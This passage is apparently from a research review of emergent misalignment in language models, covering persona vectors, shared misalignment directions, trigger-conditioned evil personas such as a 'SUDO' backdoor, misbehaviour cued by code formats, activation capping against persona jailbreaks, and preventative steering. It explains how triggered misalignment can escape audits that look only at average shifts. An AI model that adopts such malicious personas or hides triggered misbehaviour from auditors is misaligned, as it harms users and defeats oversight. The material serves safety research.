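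But a narrower rule, writing insecure code when someone asks for code, fits the examples equally well, so the argument needs a reason why the model doesn't learn only that rule. According to Li and colleagues' summary, Soligo and colleagues (2026) argue that broad misalignment is easier to induce than misalignment confined to the task. Beckmann and Butlin give a possible reason, citing Turner and colleagues (2025), who reportedly found that adjusting persona vectors reduces the training loss faster than learning the narrow behaviour.

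The speed matters because each training step moves the model furthest in the directions that reduce the loss most. If the loss falls by 0.3 for each unit towards malice and by 0.1 for each unit towards the narrow rule, the first step moves the model three times as far towards malice. Once malice accounts for most of the examples, little loss remains, so later steps move the model only slightly towards the rule. Because the data contains only code, being malicious about other subjects doesn't increase the training loss.

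A shift towards malice could also be a side effect. If the directions for insecure code and malice had a cosine similarity of 0.5, moving the model 4 units along the first would raise its projection onto the second by 2, even if malice did nothing to help fit the data. In GPT-4o, malice apparently did help, since steering with the toxic persona latent improved the model's predictions of the bad advice. Ablating the malice direction throughout fine-tuning would be a stronger test. If the model learned the task just as fast, the shift wasn't necessary for learning it.

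### The gateway hypothesis

Beckmann and Butlin propose that persona vectors are "gateway features". On this hypothesis, a model's weights already contain many ways of responding to any prompt, including contradictory ones, and the model's position along a persona vector determines which of them are available.

Beckmann and Butlin illustrate this with an experiment by Dunefsky and Cohan (2025), who trained a model to answer a coding question with a command that deletes every file in a folder. When then asked whom it would invite to dinner, the model named Hitler. The training included nothing about dinner guests, so Beckmann and Butlin infer that the model could already produce such an answer and that fine-tuning only made it accessible.

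That inference seems sound, but it doesn't show that a single direction controls access. The evidence offered for that claim is that steering has its strongest effect in a narrow band of central layers and almost none in late ones. We should expect this pattern if the model has to set its persona before it chooses how to respond, but steering in the last few layers has little computation left to influence, whatever the direction represents. Comparing persona vectors with directions for, say, topic or language would show whether the pattern is specific to personas.

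If fine-tuning adds a constant multiple of a persona vector at every token, as Beckmann and Butlin suggest it can, the projection onto that vector should rise by about the same amount on every prompt. The average change across prompts can't test this. Suppose the vector points along (1, 0, 1). A change of (1, 2, 1) on each of two prompts raises the projection by 1.41 on both. Changes of (2, 2, 2) on one prompt and (0, 2, 0) on the other have the same average, but they raise the projection by 2.83 on the first prompt and not at all on the second.

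Fine-tuning doesn't affect behaviour uniformly. Li and colleagues found that fine-tuned models were less evil on prompts further from the training data, but models given an evil persona by a prompt showed no such trend. They conclude that emergent misalignment is fundamentally different from a change of persona. The same bad medical advice also caused much less misalignment when they rewrote it as code, and across their models and datasets such changes of format reduced misalignment by 52.5% on average.

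These results count against a constant shift into an evil persona. They don't rule out a shift along a fixed direction by an amount that depends on the prompt, which even the simplest kind of fine-tuning can produce. A rank-one add-on to a weight matrix adds

(a · x) b

to the output, where x is the input and a and b are vectors that the add-on learns. The vector b sets the direction of the change, and a · x sets its size. The change is constant only if a · x is the same for every input. Suppose that b points towards malice and a points along a direction that is active on Python code. The add-on would then make the model malicious when a prompt looks like code and leave it almost unchanged otherwise.

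### Misbehaviour tied to a context

Su and colleagues deliberately trained models to adopt a character only when a trigger was present. For each character, they used 500 examples in which a trigger, such as "SUDO", came before the question and the answer was in character. Another 500 examples had the same kinds of question without the trigger, and helpful answers. The evil model's projection onto the evil vector and its evil score both rose sharply with the trigger and stayed near their original levels without it.

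Part of that rise comes from the wording of the responses, since Su and colleagues averaged over the responses and only the triggered ones were malicious. They also acknowledge that the evidence is correlational. But it still shows how an average shift can miss a change that occurs only with a trigger. If the trigger raises the projection by 2.83 and appears in one prompt out of 100, the average shift is about 0.03, which would be easy to dismiss as noise.

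The model can still be dangerous. Su and colleagues found that the evil version of Qwen refused 97% of harmful requests without the trigger. When they combined the trigger with a prompt that appealed to its evil character, it gave usable harmful instructions 95% of the time.

A model can also learn such a condition when nobody has planted a trigger. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments that fine-tuned GPT-4o on mixtures of insecure code and ordinary helpful chat. On the standard questions, at most 0.4% of the models' answers were misaligned, even when 90% of the data was insecure code. When the same questions included an instruction to write the answer inside a Python template, 22.3% of answers were misaligned in models trained on 20% insecure code, and 25.0% in models trained on 90%.

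These results may differ from OpenAI's because only Dubiński and colleagues' prompts indicated whether a good or bad answer would follow. OpenAI mixed secure and insecure answers to the same kinds of coding request. In Dubiński and colleagues' data, requests for code led to bad answers and ordinary chat led to good ones, so a model could fit all the data by being malicious only when code was involved. This would explain why OpenAI found mild misalignment on ordinary prompts at 75% insecure code, while Dubiński and colleagues found almost none at 90%, although OpenAI's grader was stricter.

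The cue can be a topic instead of a format. Dubiński and colleagues also trained GPT-4o on a set of recipes in which the 20% containing fish were poisonous. The model gave no misaligned answers to the standard questions, but when a user mentioned being bored on a fishing trip instead of a road trip, 8.7% of its answers were misaligned. Its accuracy on a general test of truthfulness hadn't fallen, so that test would not have revealed the problem either.

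In tests by Dubiński and colleagues, even models trained on 5% insecure code misbehaved when asked to answer as a Python string. The toxic persona latent's rise at 5% bad data might therefore reflect misbehaviour that OpenAI's test prompts didn't bring out. This is only a guess, because Dubiński and colleagues tested behaviour, not the latent, and used different data mixtures from OpenAI's. One could check it by measuring the latent in the Dubiński models, with and without the Python template.

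Some misalignment may also remain after later training on good data. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code and then on 10,000 examples of helpful chat. Misalignment on the standard questions fell to almost nothing, but it was still 0.41% with the Python template. The retraining had largely worked, but OpenAI's result with 120 examples, measured on standard prompts, can't show that the model had fully recovered.

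One of these experiments also weakens the finding that training a model on insecure code doesn't make it broadly misaligned if the users in the training data asked for such code. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on Betley and colleagues' data for this control and put the standard questions inside a similar request for teaching materials. On average, 7.1% of the answers were misaligned. The figure was 0.3% for GPT-4o, the model Betley and colleagues used, so the original finding mostly holds for that model.

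It can be hard to guess which prompts will trigger misaligned answers after fine-tuning. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on insecure code with a system prompt that called it a "malicious, evil assistant". Developers use this technique, called inoculation prompting, to link the bad behaviour to the prompt so that the model behaves normally without it. But the fine-tuned model also gave misaligned answers under the prompt "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI", which did not cause them in the original model.

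A researcher who has the fine-tuning data can put ordinary questions into its format, compute the projection shift for each prompt, and look at the largest shifts as well as the average. Someone auditing a model without that data has to guess which cues trigger a shift, so a small average shift on ordinary prompts shows only that the model keeps its usual persona on those prompts.

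## Checking whether one misalignment direction fits all training data

To measure a projection shift, a developer has to choose a direction first. If fine-tuning on bad medical advice and on insecure code moved a model along the same direction, the developer could extract that direction once and monitor it during any later fine-tuning. If each dataset had its own direction, the developer would need to know what was wrong with the data before choosing which one to measure.

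As later papers describe it, Soligo and colleagues (2025) found that models misaligned by different data have very similar misalignment directions. Their test has three steps, the first of which Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026), in *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion*, also used:

1. Extract a direction. Have a fine-tuned model answer many questions, and let a judge sort the coherent answers into misaligned and aligned ones. Then subtract the mean activation of the aligned answers from that of the misaligned ones, as for a persona vector.
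2. Compare it. Extract a direction from a second model, fine-tuned from the same original on different data, and compute the cosine similarity between the two at each layer.
3. Transfer it. Ablate the first model's direction in the second model, and see whether the second model's misalignment rate falls.

Both groups of answers come from the same fine-tuned model, so the direction captures how that model's bad answers differ from its good ones. This may not be the same as how fine-tuning changed the model.

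According to Nadaf, the cosines were above 0.8 in all but four layers. Soligo and colleagues took one model's direction from layer 24 and ablated it at every layer, which cut that model's misalignment from 17% to 0.25%. Ablating it only at layer 24 cut misalignment to 4%. In models fine-tuned on other data with other settings, ablating the same direction removed 90% and 78% of the misalignment. This transfer is strong evidence that the models share something that matters for behaviour. But every model in the comparison was a lightweight fine-tune of a single released model, and Soligo and colleagues cautioned that one effective direction doesn't rule out a more complex representation.

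*Follow the Gradient* (2026) summarises a later explanation for the convergence, which is that broad misalignment is a more stable solution than a narrow, task-specific one, has a lower loss, and has more influence on the pre-training text. If this is right, insecure code should lead to the same direction too, because nothing in the explanation is specific to advice.

### Insecure code breaks the pattern

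In August 2026, Li and colleagues reported a test of that prediction on Olmo-3.1-32B and Qwen2.5-32B. Besides bad advice and insecure code, they used a dataset in which the assistant expresses unpopular tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos. Training on this dataset also causes emergent misalignment. They also rewrote the medical and taste data as code without changing the content, so that the remark about recorder solos became the output of a Python function. The table gives the average cosine over all layers and the range.

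| Model | Training data of the two fine-tuned versions | Mean cosine | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo | Medical advice, financial advice | 0.77 | 0.73 to 0.82 |
| Olmo | Medical advice, insecure code | −0.04 | −0.10 to 0.02 |
| Olmo | Financial advice, insecure code | 0.18 | 0.09 to 0.37 |
| Qwen | Medical advice, unpopular tastes | 0.80 | 0.74 to 0.86 |
| Qwen | Medical advice, the same advice as code | 0.46 | 0.36 to 0.63 |
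| Qwen | Medical advice, unpopular tastes as code | −0.12 | −0.31 to −0.06 |

The two advice datasets still give similar directions. This extends Soligo and colleagues' result to another model family and to fine-tuning all the weights, so the training method can't explain why the code model differs. Format seems to matter more than content. The directions for dangerous medical advice and bad taste in music have a cosine of 0.80, even though the two topics have little in common. When the medical advice is rewritten as code, the resulting direction has a cosine of only 0.46 with the original one.

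The ablation results mentioned earlier support the same conclusion. In the Olmo model trained on medical advice, ablating its own direction cut misalignment from 4.48% to 1.30%, but ablating the code model's direction raised it to 15.28%. Li and colleagues didn't include a random direction in this comparison, so it's unclear how unusual such an increase is.

A poorly estimated direction would also have low cosine similarity with every other direction. If few of the code model's answers were misaligned, its direction could be mostly noise. The split-half check for persona vectors would reveal this.

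### Distance from the training data

Li and colleagues think emergent misalignment is better understood as ordinary generalisation, which is strongest on prompts that resemble the training data. To test this, they ran each model on the training prompts before fine-tuning it, recorded the activation at the last token of each prompt, and averaged these activations to get a centre. They defined a test prompt's distance from the training data as 1 minus the cosine similarity between its activation and the centre.

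They took 822 test prompts from real chatbot conversations, keeping only prompts that a model could plausibly answer in an evil way. A judge scored each fine-tuned model's answers for evil from 0 to 100. They sorted the prompts by distance, grouped them into bins of up to 20, and compared the bins' average scores. More distant bins had lower scores in all 12 pairings of model and training set, with a mean rank correlation of −0.73. Before fine-tuning, the models showed almost no trend (−0.07), so the distant prompts weren't simply harder to answer in an evil way.

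The correlation is weaker for single prompts, because averaging over 20 prompts removes most of the variation between them. The linear correlation across bins was −0.72. If single prompts deviate from the trend independently of one another, the correlation across them would be only about −0.22, and distance would explain about 5% of the variation.

When Li and colleagues used straight-line distance instead of cosine, the trend reversed for Gemma trained on insecure code, because its activations differ much more in length than in angle. For the advice datasets, open-ended prompts tended to be closer to the training data, so part of the trend may come from questions that leave more room for a harmful answer. For insecure code, open-endedness was not strongly linked to closeness.

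Bakman and colleagues provide better evidence that similarity is a cause, because they changed the similarity. They fine-tuned four small models on answers that were appropriate in context, such as advice to keep research data so that others can reproduce the study. The models then recommended that a mobile app keep its users' private data. Before fine-tuning, the two kinds of question had similar activations, and fine-tuning shifted them in similar ways. We would expect this in the simplest case, where changing a weight matrix by ΔW changes the output for an input h by hΔW, so similar inputs get similar changes.

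Subtracting the average activation of the test questions from the activations of the training questions during fine-tuning made the two sets of questions less alike. The unwanted behaviour became much rarer in most settings. The models fit the training data somewhat less well, with an average loss of 1.32 instead of 0.94, but they still learned most of it, since the loss started at 3.99. However, this misalignment was narrow. At most 2% of the fine-tuned models' answers to the eight standard questions were misaligned, so the experiment doesn't show that similarity also controls broad misalignment.

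### Does prompting produce a different pattern?

Li and colleagues also compared four models fine-tuned on insecure code with the same models prompted to be evil instead, either by an instruction or by eight examples of evil answers. The average correlation between distance and evil was −0.75 for the fine-tuned models, −0.08 with the instruction and +0.43 with the examples. They base their claim that emergent misalignment isn't a change of persona on this contrast.

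With the evil instruction, the correlation varied widely around its average. It was −0.66 in Olmo, almost the same as after fine-tuning (−0.65), but +0.69 in Gemma. So prompting can produce the pattern, but not in every model. The prompted models had also never seen the insecure code from which the researchers measured distance. For the version with eight examples, distance from those examples would be a fairer measure.

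Fine-tuning and prompting could use the same misalignment direction even if they spread evil in different ways. The direction describes what changes inside the model when a prompt brings out the behaviour, whereas distance describes which prompts do so. With the rank-one add-on from the previous section, two datasets could produce the same direction b but different vectors a, so different prompts would trigger the same change.

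Distance also fails to predict evil scores when the prompts differ only slightly. Li and colleagues added random tokens to the end of the eight standard questions, which barely changed their meaning but changed the evil scores a lot. In three fine-tuned models, the rank correlation between distance and evil was only −0.06 to −0.12. The misalignment direction, extracted with Soligo and colleagues' method, gave correlations of −0.06, 0.34 and 0.69. Li and colleagues got correlations of 0.53 to 0.75 with a new direction, which they fitted by regression to predict a fine-tuned model's evil scores from the original model's activations. Their own account therefore also uses a direction, though a different one for each fine-tuned model.

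These results all come from supervised fine-tuning, and the researchers haven't tested whether distance from the training prompts matters in reinforcement learning. Their judge's ratings have a correlation of about 0.6 with human ratings. This is a smaller problem for the distance result, since random errors would weaken a trend rather than create one, but a judge that systematically rated open-ended answers as more evil could produce a false trend.

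### Format, or a different kind of misalignment?

Wang and colleagues found that OpenAI's latent #10, the toxic persona latent, became more active in GPT-4o after training on insecure code as well as after training on bad advice. This doesn't necessarily contradict the low cosines, because a latent captures one component of the activations, while a mean difference includes everything that distinguishes a model's bad answers from its good ones.

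For a model trained on insecure code, the misalignment direction probably also reflects the format of the answer. Wang and colleagues note that their code-trained models tended to answer with code, which the grader didn't count as misaligned. If Li and colleagues' models did the same, code would be more common among the aligned answers, and the code model's direction would point away from code as well as towards malice.

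Suppose the first entry of an activation measures malice and the second measures how technical the text is. In the medical model, bad answers score 3 higher than good ones on malice and 1 higher on technicality, so its direction is (3, 1). In the code model, many good answers are code, so bad answers score 3 lower on technicality. They score only 1 higher on malice, which makes the direction (1, −3). The cosine between the two directions is zero, even though malice increases along both.

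A bad answer from the medical model might have an activation of (3, 4). Ablating the medical direction gives (−0.9, 2.7), which removes the malice, but ablating the code direction gives (3.9, 1.3), which increases it. This happens because the answer is so technical that its projection onto the code direction is negative, about −2.85, and setting this to zero pushes the activation towards malice. Two models that share a malice component could therefore produce the pattern that Li and colleagues found, with a cosine near zero and an ablation that backfires, though this is only a possible explanation of their results.

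Nadaf's method avoids the problem of format because the model reads the same words under both prompts. Code, one of his four subject areas, looked much like the others. The directions common to all four captured 89% of the persona directions for code, compared with 94% for sports. But these results describe how a model reads characters before any bad fine-tuning. Nadaf compared only three fine-tuned models, all trained on advice. Their shifts were very similar, with a sharing index of 0.90, compared with 0.11 for random add-ons of the same size.

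A common format isn't enough to produce high cosines either. Bakman and colleagues trained models on three sets of ordinary questions and answers, which led to misaligned answers about gender equality, privacy and physical safety. The three misalignment directions were nearly perpendicular. So the chat format probably doesn't fully explain why the advice models' directions agree. Broad misalignment, which Bakman and colleagues' models lacked, may also contribute. The comparison isn't exact, since their models were smaller and each direction came from questions about a different subject.

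The code-trained GPT-4o also differs in ways that format may not explain. Its pattern of misalignment-related latents and its mix of bad behaviours were the least like those of the other models. It was less misaligned in every category and notably less likely to give incorrect answers. Wang and colleagues attribute this to differences in how they generated the data.

The evidence so far fits a shared component that a mean difference mixes with format and other differences between the models. But the latent comes from GPT-4o and the low cosines come from Olmo and Qwen, so model differences could also explain the disagreement. One could test the effect of format by extracting the code model's direction from Olmo again, using only answers written in prose. If its cosine with the medical direction rose from −0.04 to near 0.77, format would explain most of the disagreement. If it stayed near zero,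 the case for a single direction would be much weaker.

### Shared attention heads

A common direction doesn't show whether the same parts of the network move activations along it. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, Haseeb and Tahir (2026) looked for shared parts in three versions of Qwen2.5-3B, trained on harmful medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless sports advice. They studied attention heads, the parts of a layer that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones.

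For each version, they extracted a misalignment direction at layer 23. They then copied the output of one head at a time from the fine-tuned model into the original and measured how far this turned the original's activation towards that direction. Three of the 368 tested heads ranked in the top five for all three versions. If each top five were drawn at random, all three would be very unlikely to share even one head. However, some heads may change under any fine-tuning or affect layer 23 unusually strongly, so ranking the heads in a harmlessly fine-tuned model would be a useful control.

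The researchers also replaced the outputs of each model's top five heads with the original model's outputs and counted misaligned answers. For comparison, they did the same with ten random sets of heads from the same layers and averaged the results.

| Training data | No replacement | Top five heads replaced | Random heads replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical advice | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Financial advice | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
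| Sports advice | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

These rates come from only nine prompts, with 16 answers each, but the top five heads beat all ten random sets in every model. Coherence didn't fall. The three shared heads were also partly interchangeable. When Haseeb and Tahir copied the heads' outputs from one fine-tuned model into another, they recovered 59% to 119% of the effect that the second model's own heads had on its preference for misaligned answers.

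For advice data, the convergence seems to include some of the attention heads behind the direction, as well as the direction itself. An attention head's output depends on the tokens it reads, so this still isn't a constant shift. Some misalignment also survived the replacement, so it reaches the output by other routes too. Haseeb and Tahir acknowledge that their directions may encode content or style as well as misalignment, and they didn't test a code-trained model. If the same heads drove misalignment in a code-trained model, that would be evidence for a shared mechanism despite the low cosines.

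### What fine-tuning writes into the model

Fine-tuning can misalign a model without adding the misalignment direction itself. Nadaf reports that when Soligo and colleagues used a rank-one add-on, the vector it wrote had a cosine of only 0.04 with the misalignment direction. Removing that direction from the add-on's update reduced misalignment only from 17% to 13%. The effects of the two vectors became more alike in later layers, reaching a cosine of 0.42 by layer 40, so these layers apparently turned an almost perpendicular change into one that produced misalignment. In this model, fine-tuning was not the same as adding a multiple of the direction, even though ablating the direction from the activations worked well to reduce misalignment.

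Arturi and colleagues (2025) compared the weight changes from training on different harmful tasks. According to *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026), these changes shared a low-dimensional subspace, with principal angles near 20° (a cosine of about 0.94). Principal angles measure how closely two subspaces line up, from 0° for a shared direction to 90° for perpendicular ones. Models with weights partway between those of two misaligned models were also misaligned.

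A shared subspace is a weaker finding than a shared direction. Two vectors in the same plane can be at right angles, so two datasets could change the weights within one small subspace and still push the model in different directions. The result about intermediate models doesn't establish a shared direction either. If two fine-tunes caused misalignment through perpendicular changes, a model halfway between them would have half of each change, which might be enough to misalign it. The halfway model's exact misalignment rate would be more informative, since it should be about the same as in the two original models if they share a single direction.

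Nadaf added the changes together instead of averaging them. He trained four add-ons separately, on medical, financial, sports and code data, and combined them without further training. If all four had moved the model along one direction, their effects should have reinforced one another, but the combination raised the probability of misaligned answers less than three of the four add-ons did individually. This is weak evidence against a single direction, because the effect of each add-on had probably levelled off already, and because training on harmless data from four subjects raised the same probability almost as much as training on bad data did.

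### Fewer distinctions between personas

Fine-tuning may change how a model represents every persona, as well as moving the Assistant towards a bad one. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, first released in May 2026, tested this by fine-tuning models from four families on insecure or secure code. Each model answered a 30-item moral questionnaire ten times as each of 100 characters, rating every item from 0 to 5.

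Fine-tuning on insecure code made GPT-4o's answers more extreme. The original model chose 0 or 5 in 19% of its answers, compared with 48% after fine-tuning on secure code and 73% after insecure code. The characters also became less consistent. After insecure code, repeated answers differed by at least four points in 109 of 3,000 combinations of character and question, compared with two after secure code and none before fine-tuning. The insecure model could still follow the answer format perfectly, so it hadn't simply lost the ability to do the task.

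A villain persona is a poor explanation for the answers from models trained on insecure code. When the original models played toxic characters, they rated care and fairness low. But most of the models trained on insecure code, answering without a character, rated nearly all the moral values highly, including those two.

The researchers gave three versions of Qwen3-235B 1,000 persona prompts and computed the participation ratio of the activations at each layer. Adding one vector to every persona's activations shifts their average but leaves the differences between them unchanged, so it can't change the ratio. At the final layer, the ratio was 10.5% lower in the insecure model than in the original. This drop was about 7 percentage points larger than in the model trained on secure code, and a uniform shift along a misalignment direction can't account for it.

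The effect was small outside the final layer, and averaged over all 94 layers, the insecure and secure models differed by only about half a percentage point. The final layer mostly determines the next word, so the lower ratio there may mean that the model would begin its replies to different persona prompts more similarly, not that it represents fewer characters. Both fine-tuned versions of Qwen were also much less coherent than the original, scoring about 50 out of 100 compared with 99, and each came from a single training run. A simple shift remains possible in the middle layers, where researchers usually extract persona vectors.

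The drop might be a side effect of harmful training or part of what causes misalignment. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* proposes testing this by repeating the harmful fine-tuning while also training the model to keep its original answers when it plays other characters. If the Assistant still became misaligned, emergent misalignment would not require the model to lose distinctions between personas.

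## Testing whether dispositions change while skills stay

Three kinds of experiment test whether a developer can remove a trait such as malice without losing the model's skills:

1. Change the disposition and measure the skills. Researchers steer a finished model away from a trait, then test its mathematics, knowledge and so on.
2. Teach a task and hold the disposition. Researchers fine-tune a model on data that would normally instil a trait, and try to stop the trait from changing while the model learns.
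3. Split the activations. Researchers divide each activation into a persona part and a content part, and check whether they can change the persona without harming the content.

A model can pass one of these tests and fail the others. Steering might remove malice from a finished model without harming its skills, but blocking malice during training might still slow the learning of the coding habit, if malice is the easiest route to it. Skills may also suffer even when the activations split cleanly. Suppose one number in the activation, p, represents the persona, another, c, represents the solution to a problem, and a later layer multiplies them. Although p and c are separate, halving p also halves c's effect on that layer's output. Steering can also change a trait while traces of the persona remain throughout the activation, so successful steering doesn't show that a complete split exists.

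### A floor on the Assistant Axis

Lu and colleagues changed the disposition with activation capping, which stops a model from moving too far from its default persona along the Assistant Axis. If v is the axis scaled to length 1 and τ is the lowest projection allowed, the formula is

h ← h − v · min(h · v − τ, 0).

Suppose the floor τ is 3 and an activation has a projection of 1. Then h · v − τ is −2. The minimum of −2 and 0 is −2, so the formula adds 2 units of v and raises the projection to 3. For an activation with a projection of 5, the minimum is 0, so the activation doesn't change. Ordinary steering would add 2 units to both, raising the second projection to 7 even though it was already above the floor.

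Capping a single layer had too little effect, so Lu and colleagues capped 8 of the 64 layers in Qwen 3 32B and 16 of the 80 in Llama 3.3 70B, all in the later half of the network. They tried floors at four percentiles of the projections from their role-play data. The 25th percentile gave the best trade-off, and they report that the average Assistant answer lies at about that point. That percentile seems low for a persona near one end of the axis, unless they counted from that end. Either way, a floor at the Assistant's average is strict, because it also raises many activations from ordinary answers.

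With these settings, harmful answers to 1,100 persona-based jailbreaks fell by nearly 60%, and performance on four benchmarks did not drop. The uncapped models gave harmful answers to 65% to 89% of these jailbreaks, so roughly 26% to 35% would still succeed.

Capping also changed longer conversations. In one, the uncapped Llama endorsed a distressed user's wish to leave the world behind. When Lu and colleagues replayed the same user messages to the capped Llama, it recognised the distress and suggested that the user talk to other people.

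The benchmarks were IFEval (following instructions), MMLU Pro (multiple-choice questions in many academic subjects), GSM8K (school mathematics) and EQ-Bench (understanding emotions). Lu and colleagues included EQ-Bench because they suspected that capping might weaken soft skills. Some settings slightly improved a few scores. But they chose the layers and the floor using these same benchmarks and jailbreaks, so the results are probably slightly better than they would be on new tests. A sample of 1,000 mathematics problems could also easily miss a loss of one percentage point.

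These benchmarks leave out programming, tool use, long tasks, languages other than English, open-ended recall of facts, and fiction and role-play. A loss seems most likely in fiction and role-play, because a model that can't move far from the Assistant may write unconvincing villains. The capped Qwen still accepted the role of the insider-trading broker from the earlier case study, but then refused or suggested ethical alternatives, which a developer would welcome but a novelist might not. Neither model was tested as a reasoning model, since Lu and colleagues switched off Qwen's thinking mode, so the experiment doesn't show how capping affects a long chain of thought.

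### Inducing a personality can damage reasoning

Moving a model towards an unfamiliar personality is a harder test than capping, which moves it back towards the persona in which it normally answers benchmark questions. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried this in *A Systematic Analysis of the Impact of Persona Steering on LLM Capabilities*, using the Big Five personality traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. They found individual neurons whose activity differed between text high and low in a trait. They then strengthened some of these neurons and suppressed others while testing four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on six benchmarks.

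All ten settings, high and low for each trait, lowered scores on BBH, a collection of multi-step reasoning problems. Low extraversion lowered them most, by an average of 39.5 percentage points from a starting average of about 62%. But every setting raised instruction-following scores, by 10.9 to 15.1 points.

Much of this apparent failure to separate dispositions from skills seems to come from disturbing the neurons at all, since opposite personalities moved the scores in the same direction. The study doesn't report a comparison with random neurons, which would have measured this general effect. But some of the effect must depend on the personality, because models scored about 10 points higher on average when high in extraversion than when low in it, and about 11 points higher when high in openness than when low.

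In the Qwen2.5 family, the effects on reasoning and mathematics were largest at 7 billion parameters and close to noise at 14 billion, while the effect on following instructions persisted. Personality and reasoning may be more separate in larger models, but one family is weak evidence for a trend.

Steering a smaller part of the network may preserve more skills. *Steering at the Source* (2026) compares steering a few attention heads, chosen for their influence on style, with steering the outputs of whole layers. For ordinary personality traits, the selected heads gave the most reliable results on knowledge, fluency and instruction following. For harmful personas, steering whole layers sometimes did less damage to knowledge and instruction following. The paper infers that harmful answers depend on circuits that partly overlap with those for factual reasoning. Another possibility is that a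 model playing a malicious character answers some quiz questions wrongly on purpose.

Steering even a harmless trait can indirectly affect a test score. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) tested many pairs of behaviours in three models and found that 33% to 50% of them changed together under steering. The main pattern was a trade-off between long explanations and short answers. A model steered towards brevity may get a mathematics problem wrong because it skips the working, even if it could still solve the problem by writing out the steps. Researchers can check for this by comparing steered and unsteered answers of similar length.

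Some dispositions are also part of a skill. People can tend to check their work across many tasks, for example, and this habit helps make them good at mathematics. *Do LLMs Experience an Internal Polylogue?* used its eight reasoning-style persona vectors, including a planner and a verifier, to steer models at chosen points in their reasoning. Accuracy improved in three models and fell substantially in a fourth.

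In *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* (2026), strengthening a single sparse autoencoder latent for expressions of surprise or realisation made a reasoning model change perspective more often and try fundamentally different ways of solving a problem. Latents related to personality and expertise also became more varied. Traits like these are ways of reasoning, so it makes little sense to ask whether they can change while reasoning stays the same.

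Training can also instil a disposition while protecting a skill. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *VSPO*, used steering vectors during reinforcement learning to change how models explain, express confidence, respond to misleading context and control the length of answers. For each question, the model writes several answers at different steering strengths, such as −0.3, 0 and 0.3. Each answer's reward is

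r = r₀ + αβ,

where r₀ rewards correctness, β is the steering strength and α sets how much the behaviour counts. If a correct answer earns 1 and α is 0.5, a correct answer steered at 0.3 earns 1.15, an unsteered correct answer earns 1 and a wrong answer steered at 0.3 earns only 0.15. Training then updates the unsteered model, which gradually learns to behave as if steered.

Zhang and colleagues report better control of all four behaviours than with competing methods, with equal or better accuracy on MATH and MMLU-Pro. This is useful to developers, but the method rewards correct answers throughout training. That reward could have maintained accuracy even if the behaviours were not separate from the model's skills to begin with.

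### Teaching a task without the trait

Preventative steering is the main method for holding a disposition still while a model learns. A researcher adds a trait's vector during fine-tuning and removes it afterwards. Suppose that fitting the training answers requires a projection of 5 on the hallucination vector, and the model's projection is 1. Ordinary fine-tuning would change the weights until they supplied the missing 4 units. If the researcher adds those 4 units during training, fine-tuning should change the weights less in that way. When the vector is removed, the projection should return to about 1.

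This could go wrong when the training data don't show the trait. If fitting the training answers requires a projection of 1 and the researcher still adds 4, training may change the weights to subtract 4, leaving a projection of −3 once the vector is removed. Chen and Arditi (2025), in *Follow-up experiments on preventative steering*, tested Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on correct medical answers and on answers that the model had written itself. Evil stayed at zero, while sycophancy and hallucination fell from their normal levels to about zero, a drop in the direction the arithmetic predicts. Scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, hardly changed. Chen and Arditi take this as a sign that the method is unlikely to harm performance on clean data.

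Tang and colleagues checked the method for effects that a knowledge test would miss. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and two sizes of Qwen2.5 on sycophantic or hallucinated answers while steering at strengths from 0 to 3. After each run, they measured the trait, coherence and MMLU score, and ran three tests of how the model handles unsafe requests. The table shows attack success on HarmBench, which is the share of its harmful requests that the model answered harmfully. Without steering, the fine-tuned models scored between 89% and 100% on the trait.

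| Model | Trait | Attack success at strength 0 | Attack success at strength 3 | Trait score at strength 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | Hallucination | 61.0% | 22.0% | 94.6% |
| Qwen 7B | Hallucination | 72.3% | 4.4% | 77.3% |
| Qwen 14B | Hallucination | 91.2% | 6.3% | 70.0% |
| Llama 8B | Sycophancy | 8.2% | 11.9% | 27.9% |
| Qwen 7B | Sycophancy | 20% | 14% | 59.8% |
| Qwen 14B | Sycophancy | 48% | 48% | 76.4% |

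As the strength of steering against hallucination changed, MMLU varied by at most 2.1 percentage points and coherence didn't fall. But the steering failed to prevent most of the hallucination, and it greatly changed how the models responded to harmful requests. Most of the change in those responses came at strengths up to 1.25, where the hallucination score was still above 96% in every model.

Results differed across the safety tests. On XSTest, a separate set of unsafe prompts, the hallucination-trained Qwen models still complied with about 25% to 43% of prompts after their HarmBench scores fell close to zero. With the sycophancy vector, scores on at least two tests moved in opposite directions in every model. In the larger Qwen, compliance on XSTest rose from 42% to 59%, while attack success on HarmBench ended where it started.

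### Why a hallucination vector affects refusal

Each result in the audit comes from a single training run, without confidence intervals, so the small changes with sycophancy could be noise between runs. Noise is a much less likely explanation for the falls of 39 to 85 points with hallucination, which occurred in all three models. On Llama, attack success reached its lowest point, 14.5%, at strength 2.25 and then rose again, but single runs can't establish whether the rise is real.

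The hallucination data had probably weakened refusal, so the vector may only have undone that damage. Without steering, attacks on all three models succeeded much more often after training on hallucinated answers than after training on sycophantic ones. A model trained to answer when it should say that it doesn't know may learn to answer everything, including harmful requests.

If the hallucination vector partly represents this readiness to answer, adding it during training would supply the readiness, so training wouldn't have to build it into the weights. The model would still learn to invent facts, but it would also keep refusing. One possible explanation, then, is that admitting ignorance and refusing on moral grounds are entangled. Adding a random vector of the same size during training would show whether the direction matters. Repeating the fine-tuning without the part of the hallucination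 vector that lies along a refusal direction would show whether the overlap is responsible.

The audit is a harsher test of trait prevention than Chen and Arditi's. Tang and colleagues added the vector at one layer, while Chen and Arditi added it at every layer. Steering at every layer might have suppressed hallucination much better, with unknown effects on refusal. Tang and colleagues also didn't measure any new skill, since they trained the model only on the trait. They showed that the model kept its old knowledge, but a full test would also need to show that it had learned something useful.

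### Splitting activations into persona and content

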